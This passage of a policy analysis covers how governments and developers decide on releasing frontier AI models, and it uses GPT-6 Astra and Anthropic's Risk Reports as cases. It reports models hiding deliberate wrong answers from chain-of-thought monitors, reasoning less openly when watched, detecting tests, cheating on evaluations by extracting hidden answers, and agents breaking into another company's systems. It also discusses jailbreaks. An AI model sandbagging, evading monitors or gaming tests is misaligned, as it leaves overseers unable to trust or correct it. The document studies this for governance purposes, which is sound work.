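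Kessler also told the committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order because, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials from several parts of government joined the calls with Anthropic, so Lutnick was not acting alone. But a required sign-off would have given someone outside the Commerce Department a reason to ask for the evidence in writing.

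Critics objected to both the order and how the government made it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone.

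Anthropic accepted government control in principle. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. After the order, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in demanding more process because it had just lost its best product. But GAO asked for something similar from the NRC after Davis-Besse, when the complaint was that the regulator had been too lenient.

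### Review by request

When the government issued the order against Anthropic's models, it had a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to set up a scheme under which developers can show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners for early access. The executive order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted, yet Anthropic needed a licence ten days later.

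On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, voluntarily complied with a government request to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and it shared their names with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government picking his customers.

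A request gives even less information than Lutnick's letter about why the government restricted a model. The government does not have to state a legal ground in it, and a customer who loses access has no order to challenge. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" for developers who did not follow the path in the June executive order. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening, a developer will probably treat such a request as an instruction.

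Anthropic made its own commitments when it relaunched Fable 5. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It also promised computing power for government research. These arrangements should give officials better evidence before the next release, but they don't commit the government to publishing its findings or explaining its decisions.

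Officials also lacked an acceptance criterion. As Anthropic observed, governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
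- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Using the scale to rate the June jailbreak would at least have exposed the disagreement. Anthropic would have scored the jailbreak low on the first two points, and Sacks would presumably have scored it high on the first. Officials and the company could then have argued about a specific comparison with other models, which Anthropic ran only after the order. The outline does not set a score above which a government should restrict a model, and most of the companies drafting it sell such models or have invested in their developers.

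The Commerce Department could set such a limit itself. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, BIS could publish a control under an existing holding category for newly restricted technologies. Every developer would then know in advance what would trigger a licence requirement. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

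## Risk reports that AI developers write for regulators

Boeing wrote the safety assessment for the 787's battery, but the aircraft could not carry passengers until the FAA approved it. Developers of frontier AI usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. They write down their reasons and, in some places, send them to a regulator, which can object later, but they don't have to wait for its approval. The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an exception, but it still came three days after the release.

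An AI developer is well placed to write a risk report because it has the model, the test results and the people who understand them. But it also loses money if it concludes that the model is too dangerous to sell, so the report's reliability depends heavily on what the developer is required to include and who checks it.

### The EU's model report

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm). Any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is presumed to carry this risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

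The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In its chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks for a model report, in which a developer tells the regulator in writing what risks a model poses and why the developer considers them acceptable.

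The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs that the Future of Life Institute reproduced. Regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

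The core of the model report is the developer's reasons for proceeding:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders, such as independent evaluators, influenced the decision

A safety margin is the gap between a developer's test result and the level at which it would consider the risk unacceptable. Suppose a company would not release a model that could complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers get a new model to complete 45 percent. A few months later, users with better tools might reach 55 percent. Under the code, the margin should allow for such gains, for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. The code sets no minimum margin, so the company would need to choose a lower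 limit for its own tests, perhaps 30 percent, and give a reason for it.

The second item is probably the most useful, because the developer has to say in advance what would prove its case wrong. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to write that its case depended on a short circuit staying within one cell. But a developer would still miss a condition nobody had thought of, such as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse.

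Developers must also describe their tests and, for each relevant test, include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators and attach any reports the evaluators produce. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

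The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Commission's AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version with its main reasons and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The public may therefore have the model for three weeks before the regulator has the full evidence. If the developer later has grounds to think its justification has been seriously weakened, it must update the report. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

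The AI Office receives the report with almost no redactions. The public sees at most a summary that leaves out trade secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards. The developer has to publish this summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

### What the Commission can do with a report

For the first year, the Commission could read these reports but not enforce the duties behind them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, get access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act it can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, or require the developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

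The Commission has to explain itself when it uses these powers. A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, and a request for access to a model must also give reasons. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU treaties require reasons for every legal act, and the EU's courts can annul a decision that lacks them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, which named a type of risk but gave no facts, would probably not meet that requirement.

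But these duties apply only when the Commission acts. It does not have to respond to a model report, so an official can read a weak justification and do nothing, without leaving a public record. Under LIC-504, by contrast, NRC staff have to give reasons even for doing nothing. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only about two months, too short a time to tell how hard it will press developers on what they write.

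### California and New York

In the US, state laws impose the main duties to write such reports. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of those risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

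A developer can meet these requirements without stating a safety margin or saying what would undermine its reasoning. But California goes further than the EU's model report in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU report isn't due until a model's release, and a company's staff may work with a dangerous model for months before then.

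California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions, which was impossible for the EPA assessments that staff had overwritten.

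New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian model, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Developers can probably reuse much of their material for different regulators. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, combines elements of the EU code and SB 53 in one document. But such a framework covers a company's general approach, and the people who decided to release a particular model still have to give their reasons for releasing it.

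### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a well-documented example. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
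- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

The level below is "High", where OpenAI had placed the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that can take actions such as running programs.

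OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason for tighter control, much as the EPA must when it has too little information about a chemical. But OpenAI wrote the rule itself and also decided when the evidence was good enough to go ahead.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained a second reason for caution. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the company's first model at that level.

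### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The card warns that this score may be too high because Astra may have seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

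OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

The most convincing evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protected environment. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Repeating the trial under realistic conditions was important, as the nail tests on the 787 battery had shown. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

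Tests by an outside security company, Irregular, had more mixed results. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

The first condition for the Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, which supports "some" better than "many". The company does not explain how it weighed Irregular's result against its own, although it notes that tests show only the minimum a model can do. Erring towards the stricter level was still reasonable, because missing a Critical model could leave attackers with a powerful tool, while an unnecessary designation would cause some delay and inconvenience.

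The same caution should apply to OpenAI's findings that Astra did not reach the High level for AI self-improvement or the Critical level for biological and chemical weapons. These findings depend on Astra having done its best in the tests. To check whether it would notice if Astra had not, OpenAI told the model to give wrong answers deliberately and hide the fact, while a monitor read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On one set of questions, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra covertly gave wrong answers on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

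In those tests, Astra hid its reasoning only when instructed to, so they don't show that it tends to do this. In another test, it wrote down much less of its reasoning once it knew a monitor was reading it. These results make the self-improvement scores less reassuring, but OpenAI reports them in its chapter on monitoring and does not mention them alongside the scores. Reviewers of the 787 battery faced a similar gap between an assumption and the tests supporting it.

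### Safeguards and release terms

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause serious harm in cyberspace: someone could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection against misuse. Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also look for harmful content, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. In other jailbreak tests, OpenAI measured how often the model withstood every attack in a series, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would try than a single attempt is. Four outside companies searched for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and says it has put protections in place against them.

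Training is the main protection against unauthorised actions. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

A model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. When OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work from inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such detection in 8.8 percent of cases. The rate was 0.75 percent in the original work, which several models had done. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to expand on these limits, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

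A monitoring system also reviews Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss harmful behaviour or act too late. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the model automatically. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this in its *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published at launch that many more people will see than the full card. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to complete tests of the model acting as an agent.

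OpenAI released Astra broadly under its standard safeguards. It limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend it to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write demonstration attacks, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks under standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets the people who get the wider access.

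The public had two days between the designation and the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give a date for the broader version at the time of the designation. An outside expert who thought the safeguards inadequate would have had little chance to say so before the launch.

The table compares OpenAI's public account with the reasons for proceeding that the EU code asks for.

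| Item in an EU model report | OpenAI's announcement of 1 September and the card's chapter on preparedness |
|---|---|
| Why the risks are acceptable | Several layers of safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Safety margin | None stated for hacking |
| Conditions under which the justification would fail | None listed |
| How the company decided | Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership found the safeguards sufficient |
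| Outside input | Irregular tested hacking ability, and four companies looked for jailbreaks |

OpenAI describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report, which includes details that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold a classifier's weak points, but it hardly justifies leaving out the conditions under which OpenAI would withdraw the model. If OpenAI's model report for Astra follows the EU code, EU officials can read those conditions even though Astra's users cannot.

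### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Each report must include the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk from each threat, and whether and why the benefits justify that risk.

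Anthropic must also report where its practices departed from those described in its previous report, and consider whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. Regulators would also benefit from reviewing their past practices and decisions this way, but the FDA did not do so for IDx-DR.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in choosing the board. If a decision depends largely on the argument that other developers create much the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The extra approval makes sense because this argument is easy to abuse. If five companies each reason that the other four would create the danger regardless, all five will go ahead.

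Anthropic can also change the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Anthropic may be right about its competitors, but outsiders cannot rely much on a limit that the company can relax when it becomes burdensome.

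In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable public model at the time.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The wider argument had a gap too, because AI could speed up AI research considerably, and so add to the danger, long before it fully automated it.

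METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do this kind of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. The second reason is weak because a company that had automated a field might not disclose it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. GAO likewise criticised the NRC's process at Davis-Besse without condemning the decision itself.

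Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR wrote a second review based on the changes it expected. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because better wording and a corrected count could not make up for a weak survey.

### Who checks the developer's work

The main argument for letting developers write these records is that nobody else has as much evidence. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal rules behind its safeguards while they searched for jailbreaks. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, excluding the attacking models. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, ran short of testing time. A regulator that wrote the whole record itself would probably be in the same position as the EPA's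 chemical assessors, who often have to make judgements with almost no test data.

The argument against relying on these reports is that the developer writing them wants to sell the product. It chooses which tests to run and which results to describe, and it can judge its model against thresholds it wrote. OpenAI's openness about monitoring shows that a company will sometimes publish unwelcome findings, but readers cannot tell from this what else the company knew. Small choices can also bias a report, as with Anthropic's miscounted survey answer.

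The usual answer to this conflict of interest is independent review. Anthropic's policy has good rules for it. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their criticisms as long as they leave out confidential details. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could raise concerns if the public version were misleading.

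But Anthropic requires an outside review only if a model crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions are so heavy that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to ask for a review in other cases. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. He thought it should at least do so next time. He also pointed out that the report covered only the period up to 15 July, a long delay given how quickly new models now appear.

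Some AI developers have voluntarily given outside reviewers good access. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy for its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. METR wants regular third-party assessments of the risks from internal AI use to become standard across the industry. For now participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline. The European Commission can demand information under threat of a fine, but it has less experience than METR of testing these models.

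A regulator could choose the reviewer itself and require the review before release. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go part of the way, suggesting that third parties decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, ideally with the same standards of evidence in different countries. Under Anthropic's current policy, an outside reviewer gets the Risk Report up to a week after the board and has 30 days to comment, although Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. METR published its assessment of the February report in May, when customers were already using Opus 4.6.

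## The numbers missing from frontier AI risk decisions

NRC staff who use LIC-504 can usually estimate how often an accident would happen and compare the result with a numerical guide. A developer releasing a frontier AI model has no agreed estimate and no agreed limit, so outside reviewers can check the developer's tests but not these figures. Filling in the NRC's form for a real release shows how much of the decision the missing figures affect.

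### Table D-1 for the release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because OpenAI designated it Critical for cybersecurity and published a lot about it. Suppose staff had to assess the option OpenAI chose in September 2026, which was to release the model broadly under standard safeguards and limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

The NRC's five principles need some adapting for frontier AI. Four still apply, but compliance is of little use as a driving factor because the laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to assess and report risks and set no numerical limit. The danger that Astra might act without authorisation needs its own row.

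| Driving factor | Key technical input | How well the input represents real use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth against misuse | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in hacking jailbreak tests; classifiers and account bans add further layers | OpenAI chose the attacks, and real attackers will invent others | Medium |
| Safety margin | Without hints, Astra broke out of a browser and took control of an operating system | Real software in a laboratory, but only two targets | High that Astra is dangerous without safeguards; no limit from which to measure a margin |
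| Small increase in risk | Serious attacks per year with and without Astra, and the damage they do | No estimate in OpenAI's release announcements | Blank |
| Authorised behaviour | Astra never attacked surrounding systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time | Simulated tasks, and Astra sometimes detects a test | Medium |
| Monitoring | A second system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it | Astra sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to | Low to medium |

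Other analysts could reasonably choose different confidence ratings, but they would probably also leave the figure for the increase in risk blank. Under LIC-504, an option is acceptable only if it meets every principle, so on a strict reading staff could not mark this option acceptable. They could still describe the increase in risk in words, as the NRC allows. Since 2006, the NRC has also had a qualitative procedure for inspection findings whose risk is difficult to calculate. But an NRC analyst who calls an effect "small" can compare it with decades of calculated cases, and nobody has a similar collection for AI releases.

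LIC-504 allows a partial substitute for the missing numbers. When a problem matters only under certain conditions, analysts can describe those conditions and estimate the risk if they occur. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with and without its standard restrictions on hacking similarly shows what an attacker would gain by getting past the restrictions, but not how often anyone will do so.

The row on authorised behaviour is hard to interpret because Astra's good result could reflect either better training or better concealment. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but fairly overtly. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour, but said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Astra did behave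 better in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI also found it harder to monitor. OpenAI saw Astra evade monitoring mostly when it had told Astra to do so, which favours better training as the explanation, but the fourth column should mention both.

### What an estimate would need

OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, it assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. That covers the scenarios in the NRC's risk triplet and, roughly, the consequences, but OpenAI gave no likelihoods for these scenarios.

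To estimate a likelihood, an analyst would need a base rate, or how often people try such attacks. Developers have some evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real attacks that used AI by technique. Its results cast doubt on judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use. But a developer can count only the misuse it detects, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models.

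The analyst would also need the probability that the safeguards fail. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5 percent of harmful requests got past Astra's own refusals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier then misses one harmful answer in 100. If the two layers fail independently, the share of requests that succeed is

0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085,

or about 1 in 1,200. If the tricks that fool the model also blind the classifier, the share is 8.5 percent, 100 times as high. The two backup generators that shared a fuel tank had the same weakness. OpenAI tries to avoid it in its biological safeguards by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

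Safeguards also fail less steadily than generators do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Someone with a jailbreak like that may succeed nearly every time until the developer fixes it. The average failure rate then depends largely on how often people find such jailbreaks and how long each one works before it is fixed, and a set of refusal tests doesn't measure either.

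The next missing number is the extra harm that Astra causes. Attackers already have other models and tools, so the analyst needs to compare the harm with Astra to the harm without it. Test results are a poor guide to this difference. The UK institute warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so an attack that worked there might fail against a real company. Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower costs could lead to more attacks, but only if cost was limiting attackers.

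Even with a perfect estimate, somebody would have to say how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's condition for release included no number. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that contained this condition, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### From one incident in ten years to two a week

Some invented figures show how much these gaps matter. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to use a model in a major cyberattack, and experts think the chance that an attempt succeeds is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected number of incidents per year is then between

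10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 and 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

The low figure means one incident every ten years on average, and the high figure means about two a week. If a government had decided to accept at most one incident a year, the release would pass as long as no more than 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded. That rate is well inside the experts' range, so their estimate could not show whether the release would pass.

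Testing could narrow the range, though slowly. If testers make N attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the true probability of success is below about 3/N. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. The attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers, and a change to the model or its safeguards could make the old results irrelevant.

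A single jailbreak could make even a careful estimate wrong. Suppose an attempt usually has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, but for five days a year a circulating jailbreak raises it to 1 in 10. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over the year, 137 fall in those five days and about 14 of them succeed. The expected number of successes in the other 360 days is 0.1. In this example, cutting the repair time from five days to one would prevent far more successes than improving the everyday refusal rate. Developers can also measure and report repair time.

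### Three time horizons for one model

Measurement choices can change a result almost as much as missing data can. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. To estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

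| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest, though both come from the same test runs. The ranking of models also depends on which estimate is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The middle estimate has such a wide range because excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

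METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual method suits an employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do. An official worried about hacking has reason to give the cheating more weight, because finding a way into hidden files takes some of the same skills as an attack. A reader who sees only "11.3 hours" in a decision record can't tell that the analysts had to choose how to treat the cheating.

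METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which were the key technical inputs in LIC-504's terms. A reviewer challenging the conclusion would therefore learn little from arguing about time horizons. The source of the scores is a bigger concern, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its non-public information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

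### Setting a limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how regulators could supply an acceptance criterion. It distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on how likely it is to cause a given harm. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit a model from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

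Other industries already use risk thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they can define these thresholds by capability, as OpenAI does with its Critical level.

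Setting a risk threshold before testing makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also avoids locking in safeguards that may soon be out of date. But a company can apply a threshold only if it can estimate the risk, and a fixed limit gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. Because estimates are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Analysts would agree on a tolerable risk, work out which capabilities would take a model past it, and then test models for those capabilities.

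This approach still relies on a doubtful estimate, but making it earlier is worthwhile because analysts can take their time and publish their reasoning before any particular product is waiting for approval. Analysts can't settle how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, or how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits. This is hard to dispute, because a company that picks its own tolerable risk is deciding for people who don't share its profits.

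### Models built from expert estimates

Other researchers have tried to produce the estimates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) start from the nuclear method. Assessors using their version trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in society, assign each path a band of likelihood and severity, and document their evidence and assumptions. Bands suit scarce data better than single figures. But AI assessors lack the failure records that nuclear analysts have, and must rely much more on judgement.

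The nonprofit SaferAI has gone further into detail for hacking. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies it. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the project, describes six steps:

1. Define a scenario, such as a particular kind of attacker going after a particular kind of target.
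2. Divide it into factors that can each have a number. For the course of the attack, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, from reports on past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose something measurable that indicates how much an AI model could help. SaferAI used scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
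5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor. SaferAI ran a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own.
6. Combine the factors into an overall estimate, such as the probability that damage exceeds a certain sum.

SaferAI built nine models this way. It linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as a case study.

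In an invented example of such a network, attackers get into a company's systems in 20 percent of attempts and reach its valuable data in 10 percent of those cases. Their overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If experts raise the two figures to 30 and 20 percent after seeing a new AI model's benchmark score, the overall chance becomes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, three times as high.

The weakest part of SaferAI's modelling is using benchmark scores to estimate the risk of real attacks. Jakub Krys, one of the modellers, agreed with a critic that relying on only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Some of the experts had complained that the benchmark task they were shown was not really relevant to the step they had to estimate. SaferAI plans to add richer evidence, such as simulated networks and records of real incidents. It will need this evidence because models are reaching the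 maximum scores on existing tests. Astra, for example, scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't measure further improvement.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a published study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, converts evaluations of what AI can do into estimates of damage, with the help of a small group of experts. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. The median estimate of total expected damage per year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

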